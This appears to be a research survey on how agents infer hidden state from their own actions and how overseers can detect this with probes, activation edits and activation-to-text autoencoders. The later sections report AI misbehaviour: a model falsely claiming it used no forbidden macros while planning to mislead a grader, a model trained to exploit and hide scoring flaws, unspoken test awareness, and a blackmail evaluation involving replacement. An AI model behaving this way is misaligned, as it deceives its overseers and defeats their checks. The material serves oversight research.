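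A shuffled-target control pairs activations with the wrong beliefs, which should bring the probe's score down to about zero. Many probes pass this test too easily. If a robot always sets off to the right, for example, the time since the start is a good predictor of its position. A full shuffle breaks that link too, so a probe that tracks only time would still pass. Swapping beliefs only between episodes at the same time step is a better test, because such a probe will then score as well on the shuffled targets as on the real ones.

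In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent's location reveals the colour of the signal as long as the agent keeps to its usual routes. A probe could therefore decode the colour from location alone, even if the network had stopped using the signal. To check for this, researchers can move the agent onto the other path, or replace some of its actions, and then test the probe without refitting it. If the probe's prediction is now wrong, it was relying on location. Lambrechts and colleagues' test with random policies serves a similar purpose, although they re-estimated the mutual information instead of reusing a fixed probe.

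### Pushing the estimate and watching the behaviour

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe can read, researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. The simplest way is to add a multiple of a linear probe's weights to the activations. If w holds the weights for "the robot is in cell 3", replacing the activations z with z + αw raises the probe's reading, and a larger α raises it more. If the network relies on the same information, the robot should act more as it would in cell 3.

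The best direction for reading a quantity may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one activation holds the estimate s plus some unrelated signal n, and a second holds only n:

z₁ = s + n, z₂ = n

Suppose one activation equals s + n and a second equals n, where s is the network's state estimate. A probe has to subtract the second from the first to recover s, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the network's estimate rises by 1, the activations change by (1, 0). Pushing the activations along the probe's direction by (0.5, −0.5) also raises the probe's reading by 1, but it lowers n by 0.5, which may affect something else.

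This problem may explain some of the weak results in agents. Sobotka and colleagues shifted the models' activations along their probes' directions. In the two-choice games, this moved the models' play towards what it would have been if the belief were true in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For one model in poker, the figure was about 50%. Luo and colleagues also found that shifting activations along the probe's direction had little or inconsistent effect. They then compared activations for matched situations that differed only in whether a cell was blocked, to learn how activations change when the values of the moves change. Adding this change to the activations shifted the models' choices more consistently, especially in later layers. Random changes of the same size did not have this consistent effect.

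When Luo and colleagues used the probe to choose a move and the natural change to encourage it, success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model. For the two larger models, it rose from 58% to 64% and from 59% to 68%. Part of this gain may have come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known walls with the probe's best legal move.

Balcells and colleagues likewise learned how activations depend on the belief, as well as how to read the belief from them. They changed the activations at the last ten letters to represent beliefs from a different sequence. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models predicted the next letter about as well as if they had read that sequence. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. However, the changed beliefs also implied different next-letter probabilities, which alone could have produced the effect.

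If editing an estimate in one place doesn't change a network's behaviour, the network may still use that estimate, because it may hold copies elsewhere. Arghal and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once.

### Swapping one action

The most direct way to test whether an agent infers the state from its past actions would be to replace one of those actions in a recorded history, keeping every observation the same and not editing the activations directly. An experimenter would then compute the correct belief for both versions of the history and check whether the decoded estimate and the agent's next action change as they should.

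Suppose the corridor robot has issued two "right" commands and must stop in cell 3. Replacing the second command with "wait" lowers the correct probability of cell 3 from 0.81 to 0, so a robot that infers its position should change its next command from "stop" to "right". A robot that only copies its latest command would instead become more likely to wait, so this swap can distinguish inference from copying.

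The right response depends on what the action reveals:

| Past action | Replacement | Correct change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second "right" in the dark corridor | "Wait" | Probability of cell 3 falls from 0.81 to 0 |
| Pulling the left lever, followed by a reward | Pulling the right lever, same reward | Probability that the left lever is better falls from 0.8 to 0.2 |
| Guessing box 1, not yet opened | Guessing box 2 | Probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 0.5 |
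| Deleting a file with one command | Deleting it with an equivalent command | No change |

The third row would detect self-delusion, because a deluded agent's estimate would follow its own guess. The last row tests whether the estimate responds to an action's effect rather than its wording.

The replacement action must be compatible with the observations that follow. If a robot moves forward and its camera then shows a new room, replacing the move with "wait" creates a history that could never happen. The belief update then divides by zero, so there is no correct belief to compare with. Starting with the most recent action is simplest. If the researcher changes an earlier one, the later actions stay in the record, even though the agent chose them in response to the original history.

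Reading the estimate and the next action requires only running the network on the edited history. Letting the agent continue also requires an environment in a known state, which is harder to arrange than it seems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated tool environment and restored them. Even with the same random seed, the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20%. The saved copies had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed all the differences. An experimenter who doesn't check that restored runs match the original could mistake a random tool failure for an effect of the swapped action.

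No published study appears to have run the full test, but several experiments contain parts of it. Liu and colleagues swapped whole action records, but their world model had no learned policy and they did not decode its state estimate. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues corrected a wrong entry in an agent's own call and measured only what the agent did next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Causal Agent Replay, a method that can replace an action and run the agent forward from there. Because the later observations can also change, it measures the action's total effect, not what the agent infers from the record.

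Mouseli and Moayedi's file system would suit the test well. The agent's own "lock" and "unlock" commands both return only "ok", so a researcher could replace one with the other without changing any observation. If no later event affected the file, replacing "unlock" with "lock" should change the estimate to "locked", and an agent that was about to move the file should leave it in place.

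## What this means for overseeing agents

People often oversee an agent one step at a time. Before the agent runs a command, a person or another model reads it and decides whether to allow it. This kind of review may miss problems if the agent acts on an estimate of something it can't see. The concern rests on four claims:

1. An agent's choice can depend on something that its current input does not show.
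2. The agent works this out from its own past, so a reviewer who sees only single steps will miss it.
3. The agent doesn't have to write it down.
4. The estimate can be wrong, and the agent may act on it confidently anyway.

Suppose a coding agent copies a folder to a backup drive, and the copy fails without an error message. Twenty steps later, the agent deletes the original folder to free up space. Deleting it would be routine if the backup existed, so a reviewer who saw only the delete command would have little reason to block it.

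### Choices that depend on the past

There is good evidence that agents with a recurrent memory act on things they can't currently observe. Wijmans and colleagues' navigation agents took shorter routes when they started with another agent's memory, and OpenAI's robot hand took longer to complete its next flip after researchers erased its memory. Neither change to memory affected what the agent could observe at that moment.

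Whether a language model's current input contains enough information to work out the relevant state depends on what counts as the current input. The latest tool output often doesn't show the state, but the model's whole context is also its input, and it usually contains the commands from which the model could work the state out. The model's choices can depend on those commands. For example, Qwen3-8B repeated a call far more often when Chen and colleagues removed the record of it.

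Many of an agent's choices don't depend on an estimate of the hidden state, because the agent can see what it needs or always does the same thing. An overseer therefore can't assume that every action depends on such an estimate.

### What an overseer can recover from a log

A reviewer who looks at single steps will miss whatever the agent worked out from its earlier actions, but an overseer can keep a full log of those actions. In the backup example, the log would show that the agent ran the copy command and never checked that the copy had worked.

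How much an overseer can work out depends on what else they have:

| What the overseer has | What they can work out |
|---|---|
| The latest command | Whether the command would be dangerous in most situations |
| All actions and observations, and a model of the environment | What the agent ought to believe |
| All of this and a model of the agent's policy | What the agent probably believes |
| The full log and the agent's network | The agent's activations, which still need interpreting |

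What an agent ought to believe can differ from what it does believe. Take the $50 payment that timed out, which had gone through with probability 0.66. An overseer who knows how often the payment service fails can calculate this figure from the log. Now suppose the agent pays again. If a duplicate payment would lose $50 and a missed payment would lead to a $10 late fee, paying again makes sense only if

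50p < 10(1 − p)

where p is the agent's probability that the first payment went through. This means that p is below 0.17, so the agent's estimate seems to have been much too low.

That conclusion assumes the agent weighs the costs. An agent that retries every failed call, without estimating anything, would also have paid again. The overseer could tell the two apart by looking at payments with different late fees. With a late fee of $200, paying again makes sense for any p below 0.8. An agent that weighed the costs and estimated p correctly would therefore pay again when the fee was $200 but not when it was $10. An agent that always retries would pay again both times.

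To infer what an agent knew from its action, an overseer needs an accurate model of how the agent chooses actions.

The log must also contain what the agent saw. If the harness replaced old text with a summary, the agent acted on the summary, and an overseer who reads only the original text may assume the agent still knew details that the summary left out.

### Training a policy to reveal its state

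Developers can make an agent's state easier to infer from its actions. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) did this in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* with a simulated aircraft that must stay near a target on the ground. The aircraft can't hover, so it circles. Every half second, the policy receives the aircraft's position and velocity relative to the target and chooses how steeply to bank.

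An observer tries to work out the aircraft's position and velocity from its steering commands alone. The observer knows the policy and how the aircraft flies, and starts with a rough guess that is typically off by 50 metres in each direction. It uses a version of the Kalman filter. At each step, it predicts the aircraft's state, works out which command the policy would give in that state, and compares this with the actual command:

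z = ũ − E[π(ŝ)]

Here ũ is the actual command, ŝ is the estimated state, and E[π(ŝ)] is the policy's average command in that state. If z is not zero, the observer shifts its estimate towards states that would better explain the command.

An ordinary policy can make this difficult. An aircraft flying a perfect circle around the target would bank at the same angle all the way round. Its commands would show that it was on the circle, but not where. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird therefore trained a second policy with an extra reward for being easy to track. Per unit of time, its total reward was

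exp(−d² / R₀²) + exp(−eᵀΣe / R₁²)

The first term rewards a short distance d to the target. The second rewards a small error e in the observer's estimate, and Σ sets the weight of each type of error. R₀ and R₁ control how quickly the two rewards fall as d and e grow.

They tested both policies on 14,500 simulated flights of 200 seconds.

| | Rewarded for the task only | Also rewarded for being easy to track |
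|---|---|---|
| Flights with a final position error under 10 m | About 60% | About 90% |
| Average final position error | 274 m | 12 m |
| Average without the task-only policy's failed tracks | 22 m | 12 m |
| Median without the task-only policy's failed tracks | 3.9 m | 1.3 m |
| Task reward at the 80th percentile | 80.1 | 79.1 |

With the task-only policy, the observer lost track of the aircraft completely in 32% of flights. Across all flights, the extra reward cut the median error to about a quarter of what it was with the task-only policy. It lowered the task reward by only about 1%, although training took nearly five times as many steps.

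The easily tracked aircraft still flew in a rough circle, centred slightly to one side of the target. Under the new policy, an overseer could have determined its full state from about 50 seconds of commands, or two circuits. No single step was enough under either policy.

The study compared only two trained policies, so luck in training could explain part of the difference. The observer was also overconfident. In an example flight with the new policy, the aircraft's true position along each axis was within one standard deviation of the estimate only about a third of the time, rather than the expected 68% or so.

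The aircraft always knew its exact state, so the observer only had to infer the true state. If the aircraft had been wrong about its position, its commands would have reflected the mistaken position while its flight path depended on the real one, and the observer would have had to track both. Tracking both would be harder still when the agent is a language model, because its developer can run the model to see what it would do in a given situation but can't easily list everything it might believe.

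### Estimates that the agent does not write down

Reading a language model agent's reasoning can reveal some of its estimates of the hidden state, because these agents often write their estimates down, which recurrent agents never do. Sometimes they need to, since a transformer can combine only a limited number of updates in a single pass. Mouseli and Moayedi's agents broke the file rule much less often when they reasoned in writing first.

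An agent's written reasoning may reveal fewer of these inferences as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a simple case of an estimate that a model used without writing it down. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a tool that runs code, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflicting result. It had apparently worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied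 on that. Someone who read only the reply would have thought that the answer came from the tool.

### Turning activations into text

The researchers investigated this case with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into ordinary text. It consists of two networks that both start as copies of the model under study, one of them cut short. A verbaliser receives a single activation vector h and writes a description of it. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If its attempt is ĥ, training reduces the average of

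‖h − ĥ‖²

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by giving more reward to descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The idea is that a description can help the reconstructor only if it contains information from the activations. The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model, then added a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the text readable. They tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

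However, the descriptions often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean history included a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more often true than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the model's input, so these patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so its descriptions could include inferences that aren't in the activations.

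For these reasons, the researchers use the descriptions to form hypotheses and then test them in other ways. In the arithmetic case, the descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance. They mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, confirmed that the model's earlier answer influenced the output more than the tool's result did.

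### Acting on a wrong estimate

Agents often act on wrong estimates. Some tell customers that a refund is on its way when none exists, and agents in the Frozen T-Maze head for the wrong goal after the ice moves them off their usual path. Researchers rarely find out where such an estimate came from, but Fraser-Taliante and colleagues traced one to its source.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and it still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Descriptions of its activations had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and in all five the descriptions referred to that language well before the reply and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

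The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from weak clues. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Guessing the user's "real" language was correct in those examples but a mistake with ordinary users.

The model based this guess on the user's words, not on its own past actions. The case therefore shows that a language model can act on a wrong estimate, but not that the estimate came from dead reckoning.

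An overseer can often prevent harm without knowing what the agent believes. For example, the overseer could check whether a backup exists before allowing a delete command. This works for any fact the overseer can look up, and it matters most when the agent can't undo the action.

### What a model thinks about its own situation

An agent that behaves differently when it suspects a test will give misleading results, and an overseer can't look up whether the agent suspects one. Similarly, a complete log may show that an agent has broken a rule, but not whether the agent knows that it has. The agent could base either belief partly on its past actions and their results. For instance, if every email it sends gets an instant reply, it has some reason to suspect a simulation.

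Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In each transcript, they picked 50 random positions in the model's responses and translated the activations there into text. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if another model judged that at least one of the resulting descriptions referred to a test.

In 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness of being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Written mentions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

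Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. They adjusted the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

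The percentages depend heavily on the number of positions sampled. If signs of suspicion appeared independently at 1% of positions, a sample of 50 would include at least one in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% of transcripts, and a larger sample would find them in more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test. The measure can also miss clear cases. In the blackmail evaluation, it flagged suspicion in fewer transcripts than the model did in its written comments.

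The researchers also examined models' internal representations of how they would be graded. In one experiment, the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the descriptions of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random change did. This is evidence that the descriptions captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

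In another case, during training, Claude Mythos Preview wrote a script that used macros, which its instructions forbade, and falsely stated in the script that it had used none. The descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, but nothing in its written output did. The false statement came before the rest of the code, so the model was probably planning to break the rule rather than reacting to having broken it.

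None of these experiments isolates what a model infers from its own past actions. Changing only the user's prompts often reduced the signs of test awareness, so the model drew at least part of its evidence from the prompts. Swapping individual actions, as in the test described earlier, could show how much the model's own actions contributed.

### Monitors in use

Natural language autoencoders take too much computation to run on everything an agent does. They produce about 500 tokens of text for each activation vector, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents' transcripts can be much longer, so an overseer has to choose which parts to examine.

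Probes take much less compute because they need only a simple calculation at each position. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a response by people. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own, so developers who use a model as a reviewer should be careful about how they present the agent's actions to it.

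Descriptions of activations can help an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. They gave AI auditing agents different sets of tools and asked them to find the underlying cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes found it without access to the model's training data.

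Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring flaws as a general idea, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work. Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.
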